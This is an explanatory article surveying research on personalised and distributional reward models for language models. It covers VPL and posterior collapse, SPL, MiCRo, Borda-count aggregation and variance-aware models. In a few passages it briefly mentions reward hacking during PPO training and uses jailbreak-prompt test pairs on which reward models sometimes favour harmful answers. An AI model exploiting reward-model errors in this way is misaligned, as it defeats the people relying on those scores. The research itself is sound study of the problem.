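Poddar and colleagues built two language datasets. In Pets, both types of user like birds most and rabbits least, but they disagree about whether dogs or cats come second. The second dataset draws on UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Each artificial user judges responses by just one of these scores. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

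| Users | Language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Pets, all comparisons | GPT-2 | 94.9 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | Llama 2 (7B) | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The gap of about 25 points with two types is due in large part to how Poddar and colleagues prepared the data. They removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so the types label each remaining pair in opposite ways and no single reward can get more than half of the labels right. VPL could help much less if people agreed about most things.

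With four types of user, VPL probably misidentifies the user's type quite often. A model trained only on the user who values honesty correctly predicted 77% of that user's choices, compared with VPL's 61.5% across all four types, though the other three may be harder to predict.

The language experiments also made the encoder's task easier than it would be in a conversation. Each user answered questions from a fixed list (100 for GPT-2, 16 for Llama 2), so the encoder could memorize which answer each type of user gives. Poddar and colleagues name the fixed list as a limitation. For the UltraFeedback data, they also set λ_KL to zero, so nothing stopped the distribution over z from shrinking to a point. Those runs therefore show that a personal embedding can work, but not that its uncertainty estimate is meaningful.

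VPL still beat the other methods when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of a user's answers at test time, and longer lists of answers made it more robust. Longer lists help because wrong answers are less likely to outnumber right ones. If each answer points to the right type 75% of the time, going with the majority and breaking ties at random identifies the type 75% of the time after two answers and 93% of the time after eight. When half the answers were flipped, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than a single reward.

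### When the decoder ignores the person

The ELBO can favour a solution that does not use z. If two types are equally common, a z that identifies the type has an average KL divergence from the prior of at least log 2, or 0.69. Raising accuracy on one comparison from 50% to 76% adds only about 0.14 to the average log-likelihood. In VPL's language experiments, every predicted comparison has its own KL term, so with λ_KL = 1 the model would do best to return the prior for everyone and predict the average choice. This failure, called posterior collapse, is well known in other encoder-decoder models.

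*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that VPL collapses in practice. On UltraFeedback data, the encoder's outputs for different types of user merged into one cluster. The means and log-variances drifted towards zero, their values in the prior. Replacing z with random noise drawn from the prior barely changed the predictions.

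The KL penalty cannot be the main cause of the collapse here. Kim and Kim used weights between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a divergence of 0.69 adds at most 0.00002 to the loss. With two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight but not at the middle one. Kim and Kim's explanation is that z is unreliable early in training, because preferences are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, while the decoder can already predict many choices from the full prompt and response alone. Once the decoder has learned to predict choices without z, the likelihood no longer pushes the encoder to improve, and even a tiny KL term is enough to pull it to the prior.

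#### The swap test

To test for collapse, Kim and Kim reverse each user's preferences by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison, then run the encoder again. If z describes the user's tastes, the encoder's output should change.

On the Pets data with Llama 3.2 (3B), flipping the labels reversed the sign of the encoder's mean and left the variance nearly unchanged. For example, a mean of (0.8, −0.5) would become roughly (−0.8, 0.5). This makes sense because a user with flipped labels has the opposite tastes but has given just as much evidence about them. With the larger Llama 3.1 (8B), flipping the labels changed neither the mean nor the variance, so the encoder was ignoring which response the user had chosen.

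#### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), makes this mirror pattern part of the training. It has three components.

A guidance loss penalises the encoder when a flip does not reverse the mean or does change the variance:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the mean, ℓ is the log-variance, "swap" marks the values after the flip, and η is 0.1. The cosine is −1 when two vectors point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction, so the first part is 0 when the flip reverses the mean and 1 when the flip leaves it unchanged.

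The second component lets the distribution over z take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. It is a flow, a series of reversible steps that each shift and stretch a sample of z by amounts the network has learned. In each step, the amounts for one dimension depend only on the dimensions before it, which keeps the probability density easy to compute. They also depend on an extra encoder output c, which SPL splits into two parts:

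c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap)

If flipping the labels changes c from (3, 1) to (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). The flip reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. The shift depends on c_d and the stretch depends on c_s, which helps preserve the mirror pattern through the flow.

The third component changes how z enters the decoder. VPL concatenates z with the embedding of the response, whereas SPL uses z to rescale and shift every dimension of that embedding, so that z can have a stronger effect when it is more informative.

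The mirror pattern has a drawback that Kim and Kim do not discuss. Almost nobody prefers dishonest and unhelpful answers, yet the pattern assigns half of the space of z to hypothetical users who do. If the choice probabilities were also perfectly mirrored, which is the goal of Kim and Kim's analysis of the flow, averaging over the prior would give a 50–50 prediction on every comparison, even one on which all real users agree. In practice, the guidance loss has a weight of only 10⁻⁵, so it pushes the encoder towards the pattern without enforcing it.

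#### Accuracy and collapse

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. If no units are active, the encoder gives everyone the same output. The table shows accuracy and the share of active units, both in per cent, at a KL weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Kim and Kim do not report active units for Pets in this comparison.

| Users | Llama model | Single reward: accuracy | VPL: accuracy | VPL: active units | SPL: accuracy | SPL: active units |
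|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | – | 100 | – |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | – | 100 | – |
| Two types | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 88 | 63.3 | 93 |
| Two types | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 91 | 63.7 | 97 |
| Four types | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 0 | 61.6 | 82 |
| Four types | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 0 | 62.2 | 96 |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every KL weight Kim and Kim tried and predicted no better than a single reward. SPL never collapsed and gained about five points. On Pets, VPL did worse with the larger model, which is consistent with a strong decoder relying less on z. Even then, VPL's 75% was well above the single reward's 61%, so z still contributed to its predictions.

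The results for two types show that avoiding collapse is not enough. About 90% of VPL's units were active, yet it beat the single reward by only 0.1 points. An encoder's output can vary for reasons unrelated to users' tastes, such as which questions they answered. SPL gained only about one point with two types.

These figures are consistent with the 75% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types. Kim and Kim's single reward scored 62%, which would be impossible if the two types had labelled every pair in opposite ways. Their data must therefore include many choices that do not conflict, where a personal reward adds less.

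When Kim and Kim removed components from SPL one at a time, the flow mattered most. With four types and the 8B model, the flow alone scored 59.1%, adding either of the other two components raised this to about 62.1%, and all three together scored 62.2%. Without the flow, adding the other components to VPL did not fix its collapse. The new way of using z helped with noisy labels. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, SPL with the 3B model scored 61.4% with this component and 58.1% without it.

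Collapse also occurs in federated learning, where each user's data stay on that user's own device. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the KL term, which can outweigh the likelihood when a device has little data. They replace the fixed prior with a mixture of other users' posteriors and push the two types of user towards separate points in the space of z.

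Koo and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on the inferred rewards and had GPT-4o compare the results with an untrained baseline. The win rate for helpfulness fell from 56% for users in the training data to 49% for new users with plain VPL, but only from 65% to 63% with their method. Plain VPL still beat single-reward methods for the users it had trained on, so the collapse visible in their plots cannot have been complete.

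### Groups instead of a continuum

A person's hidden variable could also be a label for one of a few groups. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use K reward functions, each standing for a group with its own tastes, and mix their predictions:

P(a over b | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · logistic(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))

Here a and b are responses to the prompt x, and w_k(x) is the weight of group k. The weights depend on the prompt, so a request for a bedtime story can give more weight to a different reward function than a request for a proof does. An extra term in the training loss favours even weights, which keeps one reward function from dominating.

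Shen and colleagues also prove that if groups have different rewards, a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum loss that more data or a larger network cannot lower. This minimum is higher when the groups' average choice probabilities differ more.

MiCRo does not require a record of who gave each label. In effect, it draws a new group for every comparison, even if the same person made a hundred of them, and it can infer the groups only from single labels by unidentified people. After this first stage, the model makes the same prediction for everyone who sends the same prompt.

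In a second stage, MiCRo personalises the weights on its reward functions using a written statement of what the user cares about, such as scientific rigour or humour. It learns to turn these statements into weights from about 50 examples for each attribute. For each example, it multiplies the current weight of each reward function k by p_k^(1/τ), where p_k is the probability that function k gave to the user's choice and τ is a setting, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. When τ = 1, this is exactly Bayes' rule for the probability that the user belongs to each group, and two equal weights with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.75 and 0.25. A small network learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and the statement.

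On RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion, MiCRo scored 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward trained on the same comparisons. On HelpSteer2, which rates responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the scores were 78.3% and 76.3%. Labels can be more informative than a stated criterion, since the same reward functions reached 89.7% on RPR when 16 labelled comparisons per attribute replaced the statement.

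Much of MiCRo's advantage on RPR disappears with a larger training set. When Shen and colleagues trained on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons and tested on RPR, the single reward function scored 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. The single reward function's weakness in the first test may have been due less to its being the only one than to its training data, 5,800 comparisons that Shen and colleagues had selected for disagreement.

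### Tests by other researchers

Almost all of these results come from artificial users who each care about one thing. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested VPL on choices made by real people. These were 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of what people want from language models. The paper kept only users with at least five comparisons and favoured questions on which tastes might differ.

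| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Single reward, more data | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

An ordinary reward model predicted these people's choices better than VPL did. VPL's margin of error on Chatbot Arena is nearly six points, so the 8B version might be no better than guessing. On PRISM, VPL was clearly better than guessing and beat the two other personalised reward models in the test.

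The comparison is unequal, however. The ordinary model learned from about 23,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 44,000 from PRISM, while VPL learned only from the filtered data. For Chatbot Arena, that data covered 23 training users, too few for any encoder to learn how people's tastes vary. The result still matters in practice, because a developer who could train VPL on the small dataset could usually train a single reward model on the large one.

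Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to guess the reasons behind a user's choices, keep the guesses that help predict other choices, and write a short description of the user. It improved a language model's judgements about Chatbot Arena users by up to 4.4 points. But when they added the descriptions to the ordinary reward model, any improvement was within the margin of error.

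VPL did worse still in robot control. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) compared VPL with the paper's own method, P3L, using simulated users who each had one objective, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. P3L subtracts the embedding of each rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's reward is a weighted mix of those directions. The table shows the percentage of a user's held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

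| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 70.2 | 66.7 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Robot arm, four targets | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Humanoid | 76.3 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 77.9 |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 50.0 | 50.4 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 53.2 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 55.3 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |

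VPL scored below the single reward in five of the six tasks, even though it received the identity of the annotator who gave each label. Kalra and colleagues observed posterior collapse in tasks with many possible states and long trajectories. Training VPL on the humanoid took about five hours, compared with less than 15 seconds for P3L.

P3L's predictions did not always lead to good behaviour. In the kitchen with two tasks, its policies succeeded 83% of the time when it was given the annotators' identities but only 33% without them, close to VPL's 36%. Like MAVRL's objective, P3L's weighting of the directions averages log-likelihoods instead of summing them, so the weighting is not Bayesian.

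Kalra and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues, and Kim and Kim worked with different data, and each group found settings in which VPL did no better than a single reward, although all three were promoting rivals to VPL and people rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. Poddar and colleagues' own results for VPL come mostly from users designed to disagree.

### What each method needs

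| Method | Must know which labels share an author? | Input from a new user | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Yes | 2 to 16 labelled pairs | Size of z |
| SPL | Yes | Up to 8 labelled pairs | Size of z |
| MiCRo | No | A written criterion, or about 16 labelled pairs | Number of reward functions |
| SynthesizeMe | Yes | Usually 5 to 15 labelled pairs | None |
| P3L | No, but it helps | Any number of labelled pairs | Number of directions |

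A random code for each annotator is enough to show which labels came from the same person, but many datasets lack even that. MiCRo works without this information, though its second stage needs examples with written criteria. Its results change little once there are enough reward functions, so the exact number may not matter much.

Kalra and colleagues criticise VPL for needing a fixed number of answers, and they had to train a new model for each number they tested. This limit comes from the simple encoder they used. The attention layer in VPL's language version can accept different numbers of answers, and Poddar and colleagues gave it between two and eight in the test with four types.

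Getting enough labels from each person is a harder problem. When Kim and Kim gave SPL only two to four pairs per user, its advantage over a single reward fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 people, or about two and a half each. Their filters kept only 1% of these people.

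## A distribution of rewards for each response

Many preference datasets do not record who gave each label, so a model cannot infer a hidden variable for each person from them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) instead gives each response a distribution of rewards, which should be wider the more people disagree about the response.

### Hidden context

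Hidden context is anything that affects a person's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is an obvious example. Another is the instruction the annotator received. If a company asks half its raters to choose the more helpful answer and half to choose the less harmful one, then pools the labels, the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction each rater followed. Random lapses of judgement also count, so Thurstone's model is a special case of a model with hidden context.

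Write u(a, z) for the reward of response a in hidden context z. The votes show only how often a beats b as z varies:

P(a over b) = probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting half. A reward model with one score per response has to combine all these contexts somehow.

### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model combines differing preferences by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. If there are unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and the model can give every response any score, response A has a higher fitted reward than response B exactly when A has a higher Borda count.

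Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing A's reward r_A slightly does not change the loss. Setting that slope to zero gives

Σ_B logistic(r_A − r_B) = Σ_B P(A over B)

where B runs over the other responses. In other words, the model's predicted win rate for A, averaged over opponents, equals A's actual average win rate. Now add ½ to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a higher win rate requires a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the votes really follow a Bradley–Terry model. The ranking result does not need that assumption. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof without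 the small penalty on large rewards that they include.)

#### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds made-up values for three kinds of advice and assumes that 80% of users come from high-income families. The last column sets the fitted reward for grant advice to 0.

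| Advice | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Campus life | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Grant advice has the highest average value and the lowest fitted reward, so a chatbot trained on this reward would learn to avoid it. The fitted rewards predict that essay advice beats campus life 87% of the time and grant advice 93% of the time. The true figures are 100% and 80%. Both pairs average 90%, as the theorem requires.

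If low-income students valued grant advice at 4 instead of 12, its average value would drop to 1.6, the lowest of the three, but every student would still vote the same way. No fitting method could therefore recover the averages from these comparisons. Least-squares fitting could recover them from ratings if students rated advice by its value on a common scale, because it converges to the average rating.

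#### Borda count is not majority rule

Borda count can also overrule a majority, so the high-income majority alone does not explain this result. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats each rival with 60% of the vote. But B beats C with 90%, so its Borda count is 0.65, compared with 0.60 for A. (The paper's figures are 0.60 and 0.57, because it counts each option as tied with itself.) Bradley–Terry fitting therefore ranks B first.

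Without C, A would win, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer, because the number of paraphrases can affect the rewards. They also point out that developers often replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. That changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win and would put A first in this example.

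One advantage of Borda count is that it ranks responses by their average value when hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, provided the noise is reasonably well behaved. It also limits the influence of extreme preferences, because it uses only how each person ranks the responses. Limiting this influence hurt the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Another drawback is that people can gain by voting dishonestly, for example by voting against the closest rival of their favourite response even when they like the rival.

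Real reward models may not follow the rule exactly, because their scores for different responses share parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is a linear function of fixed features can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first.

### Learning the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean–variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It treats the reward as normally distributed, so

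P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

This model uses Thurstone's formula with a learned amount of noise for each response. If response A's mean reward is 1 higher than response B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2 instead, it wins 69% of the time. A single-reward model could match the 69% only by reducing the gap between the rewards.

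Their categorical model outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1. It computes the probability that A beats B by adding the probabilities of all combinations in which A's reward is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a bell curve, the distribution can have two separate peaks. For example, if A's reward is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and B's is always close to 0.5, A wins 70% of the time.

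Both models learn by maximum likelihood. Their spread represents disagreement between people rather than a lack of data, so it should remain even after unlimited comparisons. *RewardUQ* instead assumes that each response has one true reward and that all the randomness is in the vote, so enough data would remove the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets consistency depend on known facts about the annotator instead of on the response.

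The mean–variance and categorical models also treat the rewards of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of all users love answer A and half love answer B. The two reward distributions are the same whether A and B appeal to the same half or to opposite halves. For normally distributed rewards, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options cannot determine how the rewards are correlated, but choices of the best of three can.

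#### A synthetic check

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their models on options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their number. The others are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so every option's average value equals its number. But option 0.9 has a Borda count of about 0.5, the same as option 0.4. The single-reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value. Both distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

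### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For a more realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt usually reveals which objective the rater was given. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the other objective. Its labels agreed with human labels for the same objective 63% of the time, which they say is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators.

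They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) into reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of chatbot responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response is safe and the other is harmful. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

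| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean–variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean–variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

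The cautious versions rank responses by the first percentile of their reward distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because it is helpful but also dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their first percentiles are about −1.5 and −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

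The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the single reward. The cautious mean–variance model did so in only nine fewer pairs than the single reward. When responses were ranked by mean reward, both distributional models did worse than the single reward, so the benefit comes entirely from using the spread. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards.

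They also measured how much hidden context there was in the data:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

If the mean rewards of the responses have a variance of 3 and the variance of the reward for a single response averages 1, r² is 0.75. Lower values indicate more hidden context. With the mean–variance model, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models gave the lowest r² for the combined labels, even without data on which objective each label was for. Values of r² are only useful for comparisons within one type of model, because the two models gave 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data.

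### Disagreement between real annotators

The hidden context in that experiment was artificial. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which response was better, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses contributed to disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

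They compared Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean–variance training with their own version, which makes three changes. It allows the two rewards to be correlated, with a higher correlation when more annotators call the pair a tie. It converts the difference between the rewards into a graded answer: a tie below 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5 and a strong preference above that. Finally, it trains the model to match the full spread of the annotators' answers.

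To test whether a model could detect disagreement, they measured the probability that it rated a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed (0.5 for random guessing).

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: spotting disagreement | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: spotting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
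| Mean–variance, original | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean–variance, new version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The original version detected disagreement slightly better than chance but was poor at predicting which response people preferred. The new version improved on both, though its score of 0.615 for detecting disagreement is still weak. A model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's one-to-five ratings scored 0.648, with an accuracy of 65.9%. Ratings of single responses evidently help, perhaps because a comparison does not show which of the two responses people disagree about.

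### A scale that votes cannot fix

Mean–variance models have a more basic problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state precisely in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant c doesn't change P(A over B), because c cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula. For example, A has a 76% chance of winning whether the means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves the probability unchanged, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

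Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by c does not change r² or the cautious ranking by μ − 2.33σ. But it can change the ranking under the cautious rule of Hahami and colleagues, which subtracts the variance divided by twice a coefficient from the mean. With a coefficient of 1, a response with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which beats a response that is certainly worth 0. Tripling all means and standard deviations gives it a mean of 3, a variance of 9 and a score of 3 − 9/2 = −1.5, so it now loses.

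The problem can be worse when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The constant could then, in principle, differ between prompts, so a wide distribution for one prompt would not necessarily indicate more disagreement than a narrow one for another. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs avoid the scale problem, because tripling all the rewards and their spread would make ties rarer, but the cutoffs still leave the level of the rewards undetermined.

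### Two thresholds for each response

Fang and colleagues fix both the scale and the level by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether its reward passes a low threshold τ_1, and whether it passes a high threshold τ_2. These anchor labels amount to calling the response bad, normal or good. If the reward is normally distributed, it passes threshold k with probability

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ)

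Let z_k be the value for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then

μ − τ_1 = σz_1 and μ − τ_2 = σz_2

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ:

σ = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

and putting σ back into the first equation gives

μ = τ_1 + σz_1

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. Then z_1 is 0.994 and z_2 is −0.994, so the standard deviation σ is 2/1.988, or about 1.01, and the mean μ is −1 + 1.01 × 0.994 = 0. If the probabilities were 0.69 and 0.31, the mean would still be 0 but the standard deviation would be about 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, because a response that passes the threshold at −1 84% of the time could have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

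The choice of thresholds sets the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. The choice also affects accuracy. If the thresholds are too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost every response gets the same label.

Training minimises the loss on the comparisons plus a weight λ times the loss on the three quality classes. The comparisons use the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of majority labels. Fang and colleagues prove that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets.

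#### Simulations

In simulations with known rewards, Fang and colleagues compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model and a plain mean–variance model, using 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds. Their method recovered the means and standard deviations much better than the plain mean–variance model. It kept its advantage even when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

These anchor labels came from random draws of each response's reward, so a response with a wider distribution was less predictable, as the derivation requires.

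#### Real datasets

Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from other models. They used Skywork, a reward model, and the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded each response on six qualities. They labeled responses with scores in the bottom quarter as bad and those in the top quarter as good.

The training comparisons came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. In PersonalLLM, ten reward models served as the annotators. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

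| Training data | Llama model | Bradley–Terry | Plain mean–variance | Skywork anchors | Pro anchors | Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
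| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

Anchors helped most with MultiPref and made little difference elsewhere. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the best anchored 1B model beat Bradley–Terry by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The plain mean–variance model was roughly as accurate as Bradley–Terry overall, so the way Zhang and colleagues trained it may partly explain its poor accuracy in their test.

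The improvement may come from Skywork's labels rather than from fixing the scale. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, and its labels carry some information about which responses are good. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would have separated the two explanations, but Fang and colleagues did not do this. Copying the labeling model cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because the 8B model trained on MultiPref with Flash's labels scored 83.1%, slightly above Flash's own 81.7%.

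A bigger problem with using the anchors to measure disagreement is that Skywork and the DeepSeek models each gave a response one grade, not a range of grades from different people. If a reward model learned to predict those grades perfectly, the anchor loss would push its standard deviations towards zero, however much people disagreed. Only the comparisons reflect human disagreement, and they cannot determine the scale. Fang and colleagues show that anchors weaken the correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations, but they do not test whether the standard deviations match disagreement between annotators.

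#### Choosing and training responses

Fang and colleagues also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve the responses of Llama 3.2 (1B). In one test, a reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. In the other, a reward model supplied the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, evaluated the results.

The anchored models picked better responses than the others, and ranking by a lower quantile of the reward distribution improved the choices further. During PPO, scores under the plain mean–variance model and under a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels soon fell, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The anchored models stayed stable. Although people did not judge any of the responses, these results suggest that the estimated spread is useful for avoiding unreliable rewards,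 even if it does not measure human disagreement.

### Predicting what one person wants

A reward distribution describes a population, so, as Poddar and colleagues object, it can't accurately predict the reward for a particular user. In the college example, a perfect model would learn that grant advice is worth 1 to most students and 12 to a fifth of them. It would make the same prediction for a student who had chosen grant advice ten times as for one who had never wanted it. VPL could use those ten choices if it had been trained on data that showed which labels came from the same person.

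The cautious rule does not help the low-income students either. It leaves the grant out because the first percentile of the reward is 1 for grant advice and 3 for essay advice. Helpful but dangerous answers and advice that is vital to a minority can have equally wide reward distributions, so a rule that avoids one will tend to avoid the other.

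## Hidden factors inside language-model reward models

A wide reward distribution shows that people disagree about a response, but not which of its qualities they disagree about. Some researchers therefore put hidden variables inside the reward model to represent those qualities. They hope to separate what people value from surface cues such as length, and to detect unreliable scores. Both would help against reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

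### Weights and features

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an account of how people judge responses. A rater reads the prompt and decides what matters, for instance safety if the request is dangerous, then looks at features of each response, such as its coherence, and reaches an overall judgement. Variational Reward Modeling (VRM) has a hidden variable for each stage. The variable w is a list of weights on the objectives, and z is a list of features of a response. A decoder computes a reward from w and z, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the rewards of two responses to predict which one the rater will choose.

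A weighted sum illustrates the idea, although the real decoder is a neural network. Suppose a refusal scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, which suit a dangerous request, the refusal gets 2.4 and the answer gets 0.4. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the refusal gets 0.3 and the answer gets 1.8.

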